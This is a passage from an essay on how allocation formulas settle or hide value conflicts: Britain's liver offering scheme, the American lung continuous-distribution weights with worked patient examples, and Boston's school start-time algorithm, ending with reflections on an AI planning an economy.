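Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer for a liver than people over 60, and the BBC reported that the gap had since grown to 156 days. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident after joining the list. She found that her doctors couldn't override it and that she couldn't appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

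Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. That is a reasonable defence of putting the 65-year-old first, but it is based on need, while the official goal was benefit. Besides correcting a technical mistake, a longer horizon would therefore move some livers from people about to die to people who could wait but have more years ahead of them.

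Some objections concern things the score omits. The surgeon Nigel Heaton pointed out that his younger patients were mostly born with liver disease or developed it early, and had not caused it by drinking or taking drugs. This will matter to someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their choices, but not to someone who thinks addiction is an illness or that doctors shouldn't judge patients.

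Patients also want the score to take account of suffering. Seven patient organisations made a joint submission, published in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asking the health service to include quality of life. One patient described an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep or work. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide in case life on the list got any worse. These patients might lose few days of life by waiting, so a formula that measures only days gives them low priority. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that usually appears in early adulthood, so its members would gain from the change. Its argument could still be right, and a disinterested planner would have to answer it.

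The program also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer, and for most of its first three years it rarely offered livers to the cancer patients. Both sides could recognise this as a mistake whatever they thought about age or drinking.

### What had changed by 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 and removed one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, in May 2023. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports mixed results. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since 2018 the annual figure has varied between 6% and 12%. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. An earlier study by the scheme's developers, summarised by the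 Children's Liver Disease Foundation, found that waiting-list deaths fell during the scheme's first two years.

In 2025 a draft review for the health service went further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, shows that the review recommended a score based on need, which would include quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. It also proposed an appeals process, a simpler design and a priority calculator. PSC Support welcomed these ideas but complained that the health service had not made changes it agreed to more than five years earlier. In mid-2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the aim as giving each liver to whoever would benefit most.

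The same body acted faster on hearts. In December 2026 it announced that children would often get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts, after doctors, families and members of parliament had complained that urgently ill children waited up to five times longer. It expected child heart transplants to rise by a third, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Each extra heart for a child is one that an adult doesn't get. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, made a similar point about livers when he told the BBC that any change that favours one group disadvantages another.

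### How Americans weigh a lung patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules for allocating organs, used to sort lung patients into groups. One group might contain everyone with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and the most urgent patients in that group came first (OPTN 2024). A dying patient a mile outside the boundary could rank below a healthier one inside it. In March 2023 OPTN replaced the groups with *continuous distribution*, which gives every patient a single score out of 100. It chose lungs as the first organ for the new system (OPTN 2021).

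OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights and a later revision:

| Attribute | Weight from 2023 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology: blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder | 15 | 14.17 |
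| Access: 20 points for under-18s, 5 for people who once donated an organ (before revision) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

The table makes some controversial trade-offs explicit. Under the 2023 formula, a child gets 20 points for being a child, as many as an adult gets for urgency if she can expect to live only about 24 days. Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours utilitarian aims because other considerations are hard to measure. That seems too strong, because the American score also rewards people for having donated an organ, which is a matter of gratitude rather than medical benefit, although OPTN still had to decide that gratitude was worth 5 points.

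To choose the weights, OPTN drew on comparisons by the public and transplant professionals, a method similar to Frisch's interviews with politicians. If someone finds it equally hard to refuse two patients, one of whom scores 20 percentage points higher on urgency and the other 50 points higher on closeness to the donor, then urgency matters two and a half times as much to that person as closeness, which is the ratio of 25 to 10. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of analysis produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for access, though the final policy gave access 25%. An average can also hide disagreement, since if half the participants want a weight of 5 and half want 25, the average is 15, which nobody chose.

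The lung committee wanted more evidence before setting the weights for urgency, survival and distance, so researchers simulated the effects of different combinations. Slides from the University of Nebraska Medical Center show one of these comparisons, with urgency given either the same weight as survival after transplant or twice as much. A simulation can estimate how many people would die on the waiting list in each case, but the committee still had to decide how many of those deaths to accept in return for longer lives after transplant.

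### Two patients, two orders

Two invented patients show how much the weights matter. Ruth can expect to live 62 days of the coming year without a transplant, and 3.2 of the next five years with one. Omar can expect 126 days without a transplant and 3.8 years with one. Ruth's hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, and Omar's is 40. Both are adults and equal on everything else, so the other points cancel out.

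OPTN's 2023 formulas give Ruth 56% of the available points for urgency, 64% for survival and 72% for distance. Omar gets 30%, 76% and almost 100%. Multiplying these by the two sets of weights gives:

| | Ruth, 2023 weights | Omar, 2023 weights | Ruth, revised weights | Omar, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 14.0 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 |
| Survival | 16.0 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Distance | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
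| Total | **37.2** | 36.5 | 39.1 | **40.0** |

Ruth gets the lungs under the 2023 weights, but Omar gets them under the revised ones. Neither patient's health has changed, and nobody has done either of them a favour. The revision also introduced a steeper scale for distance, which would put Omar ahead by 39.8 to 32.1.

The order can also reverse for a purely moral reason. If distance keeps its original 10% weight but survival counts twice as much as urgency, Omar outscores Ruth by 40.3 to 37.9. A doctor who wants to save whoever is closest to death would choose Ruth, while one who wants each pair of lungs to last as long as possible would choose Omar.

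Whether distance should get more weight depends partly on facts. In October 2025 the government agency that oversees OPTN reported that staff had increasingly been giving lungs to patients out of order since the new system began. OPTN's board hoped that giving distance more weight would make the order easier to follow, because journeys would be shorter and fewer hospitals would be near the top of each list. If the change prevents enough skipping, it might even help some patients like Ruth, who gain little from a high place on a list that staff ignore. Monitoring could show whether the change has these effects.

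OPTN adopted the revision by emergency vote in November 2025, and its monitoring schedule dates the change from 7 May 2026. The resolution requires public comment and ends the change after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, asked OPTN to pause and include patients in the process. Hospitals may also have an interest in the outcome, because American transplant centres, unlike Britain's seven liver centres, compete for money, and the weight on distance affects which of them get organs.

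The early results of continuous distribution are encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, and the UNMC slides add that the sickest patients got lungs faster. Most of this evidence compares periods before and after the change, so the new score may not account for all of the improvement. Patients with blood type O, who can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, did worse than OPTN intended, so it corrected the points for blood type in September 2023, six months after the launch. It was planning a further correction when the problem of skipped patients interrupted that work.

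The November resolution covered every active policy that scores distance in this way, but OPTN published new formulas only for lungs. Other organs would need their own weights. Sandhu and Goldberg's *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* lists usefulness, fairness and priority for the sickest among the principles of allocation. These principles can conflict over a liver, as they do in the case of Ruth and Omar.

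### Boston's school buses

The dispute over Boston's school timetable was just as bitter, although nobody's life depended on it. The city spent more than $100 million a year on school transport. One bus can serve three schools if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but if all three started at 8:30, the city would need three buses.

In 2017 a team from MIT won a competition to improve Boston's school bus system. Its program assigned pupils to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, this cut the bus fleet by 7% that summer. The team's next task, helping the city choose new school start times, caused much more trouble.

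Officials wanted teenagers to start later, because research suggests that more sleep improves their health and school results. The plan would have raised the share of high-school students starting at 8 a.m. or later from 27% to over 94%. Officials also wanted younger children to finish by 4 p.m., and promised to spend any savings on schools. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) calls the savings "unspecified", so parents giving up their mornings could not tell how much money schools would gain.

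To keep transport costs down, the plan moved many younger children to the early slots. It changed the start times of 84% of the city's 125 schools. Several elementary schools would have started at least two hours earlier, according to Jamaica Plain News, and some children would have had to be in class by 7:15. Parents who worked until evening faced higher bills for after-school care, as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," one parent told officials at a meeting, according to a press report collected by QUEST, a parents' group.

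More than 5,300 people signed a petition within days. The School Committee had approved the policy on 6 December, after what the district described as 18 months of consultation and 17 meetings. But in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), parents complained of poor outreach. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In a letter quoted in Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, he admitted that it caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", so officials had evidently given that disruption too little weight.

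Keeping the old timetable also had losers, because most high-school students went on starting before 8 a.m. The team's data had shown that schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to have the start times parents preferred, according to press coverage quoted by Best Practice AI. Some protesters were therefore defending an advantage as well as their children's sleep. But a bus driver with a five-year-old could reasonably object to paying for childcare so that someone else's teenager could sleep later. Parents within every school had told the district they wanted opposite things, so no timetable could have pleased them all.

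### What the formulas did with the objections

Few of these objections are purely about interest, fact or value, but it is possible to say which predominates and what happened to it:

| Objection | Mainly about | Effect of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors may favour their own patients | Interest | Largely settled it for livers in the national scheme |
| The score is wrong about liver cancer | Fact | Caused the problem, but let researchers demonstrate it |
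| Years after the fifth should count | Value, with missing data | Buried it in the outcome measure |
| People who caused their illness should wait | Value | Left it out |
| Nearby patients should get lungs first | Fact, value and hospitals' interests | Moved it into the weight on distance |
| Urgency should count more than later survival | Value | Moved it into the weights |
| Earlier finishes will cost parents money | Interest | Made it easier to see before the change took effect |
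| Better-off areas have the best start times | Value and interest | Made it easier to see |
| Teenagers' sleep matters less than small children's | Fact and value | Moved it into the timetable's aims |

Defenders can fairly say that these conflicts existed before the formulas. A surgeon who chose one patient over another also weighed age against urgency, but nobody could inspect the weights. Meredith learned how the score affected her from a website built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Anyone can now change one number in such a calculator and see the result, which is impossible with a doctor's private judgment. OPTN corrected the points for blood type nationwide within months, without having to persuade each hospital.

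But people can debate weights only if they can see and understand them. The five-year limit was public and patients objected to it early, but a review addressed its effects only after years of complaints. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that officials prefer calculations partly because an appearance of objectivity lets them avoid an endless argument about values. The researchers don't want to return to unrecorded decisions by doctors, but they want the public to debate the moral basis of such systems as well as the details of each one.

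Some patients also defend discretion. PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who gets the livers outside the national scheme until a better score exists, because doctors have used that freedom to help people whom the national score disadvantages. The same freedom would let a doctor favour a friend. A formula without exceptions prevents this, but it also prevents justified help unless its designers foresaw the case or allow appeals.

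In Boston, formulas changed the form of the argument over school start times but did not end it. Although the timetable failed, the School Committee adopted a policy listing measurable aims for future start times, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. Parents can then argue about the aims before anyone calculates a timetable. A Boston Globe opinion article had urged readers not to blame the algorithm for doing what officials asked, and QUEST's *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) included the question, "Why have algorithms been blamed for political decisions?" The parents were right to object to the aims, but a more accurate program would not have changed those aims.

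### From one resource to a whole economy

These cases are a limited guide to what would happen if an AI planned a whole economy. They are well known because people complained, and many allocation formulas draw little complaint, such as the one that set Boston's bus routes. The cases therefore show that value conflicts can persist when the allocator has nothing to gain, but not how often they do.

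Organs should in some ways be easier to allocate than most goods. Everyone involved wants patients to live, doctors have already decided who is eligible, and days of life provide a common measure. If people who agree on this much still disagree about how to weigh old patients against young ones, they are unlikely to agree on how many hospitals are worth one railway. An economic planner would also need facts that blood tests and bus timetables don't provide.

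A whole economy is easier in another way, because a planner with many goods can compensate people. Boston could have offered free after-school care to families with early finishes, and some of the protesters might then have accepted the timetable. Koster's experiment, in which an AI looked for a popular way to share money, relied on money being easy to divide. But a planner can't give Ruth part of a lung transplant, or compensate her for her death with other goods.

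A wider plan could also increase the supply of livers. The BBC found that both sides of the liver dispute agreed more donors would spare them the choice between patients. A liver formula takes the number of donors as given. An economic planner could pay for more nurses to talk to donors' families, or for machines that keep damaged livers usable, which might save both the 65-year-old and the 30-year-old. But the planner would have to take the money from something else, perhaps the schools, and decide how many hours of teaching to give up for an extra liver.
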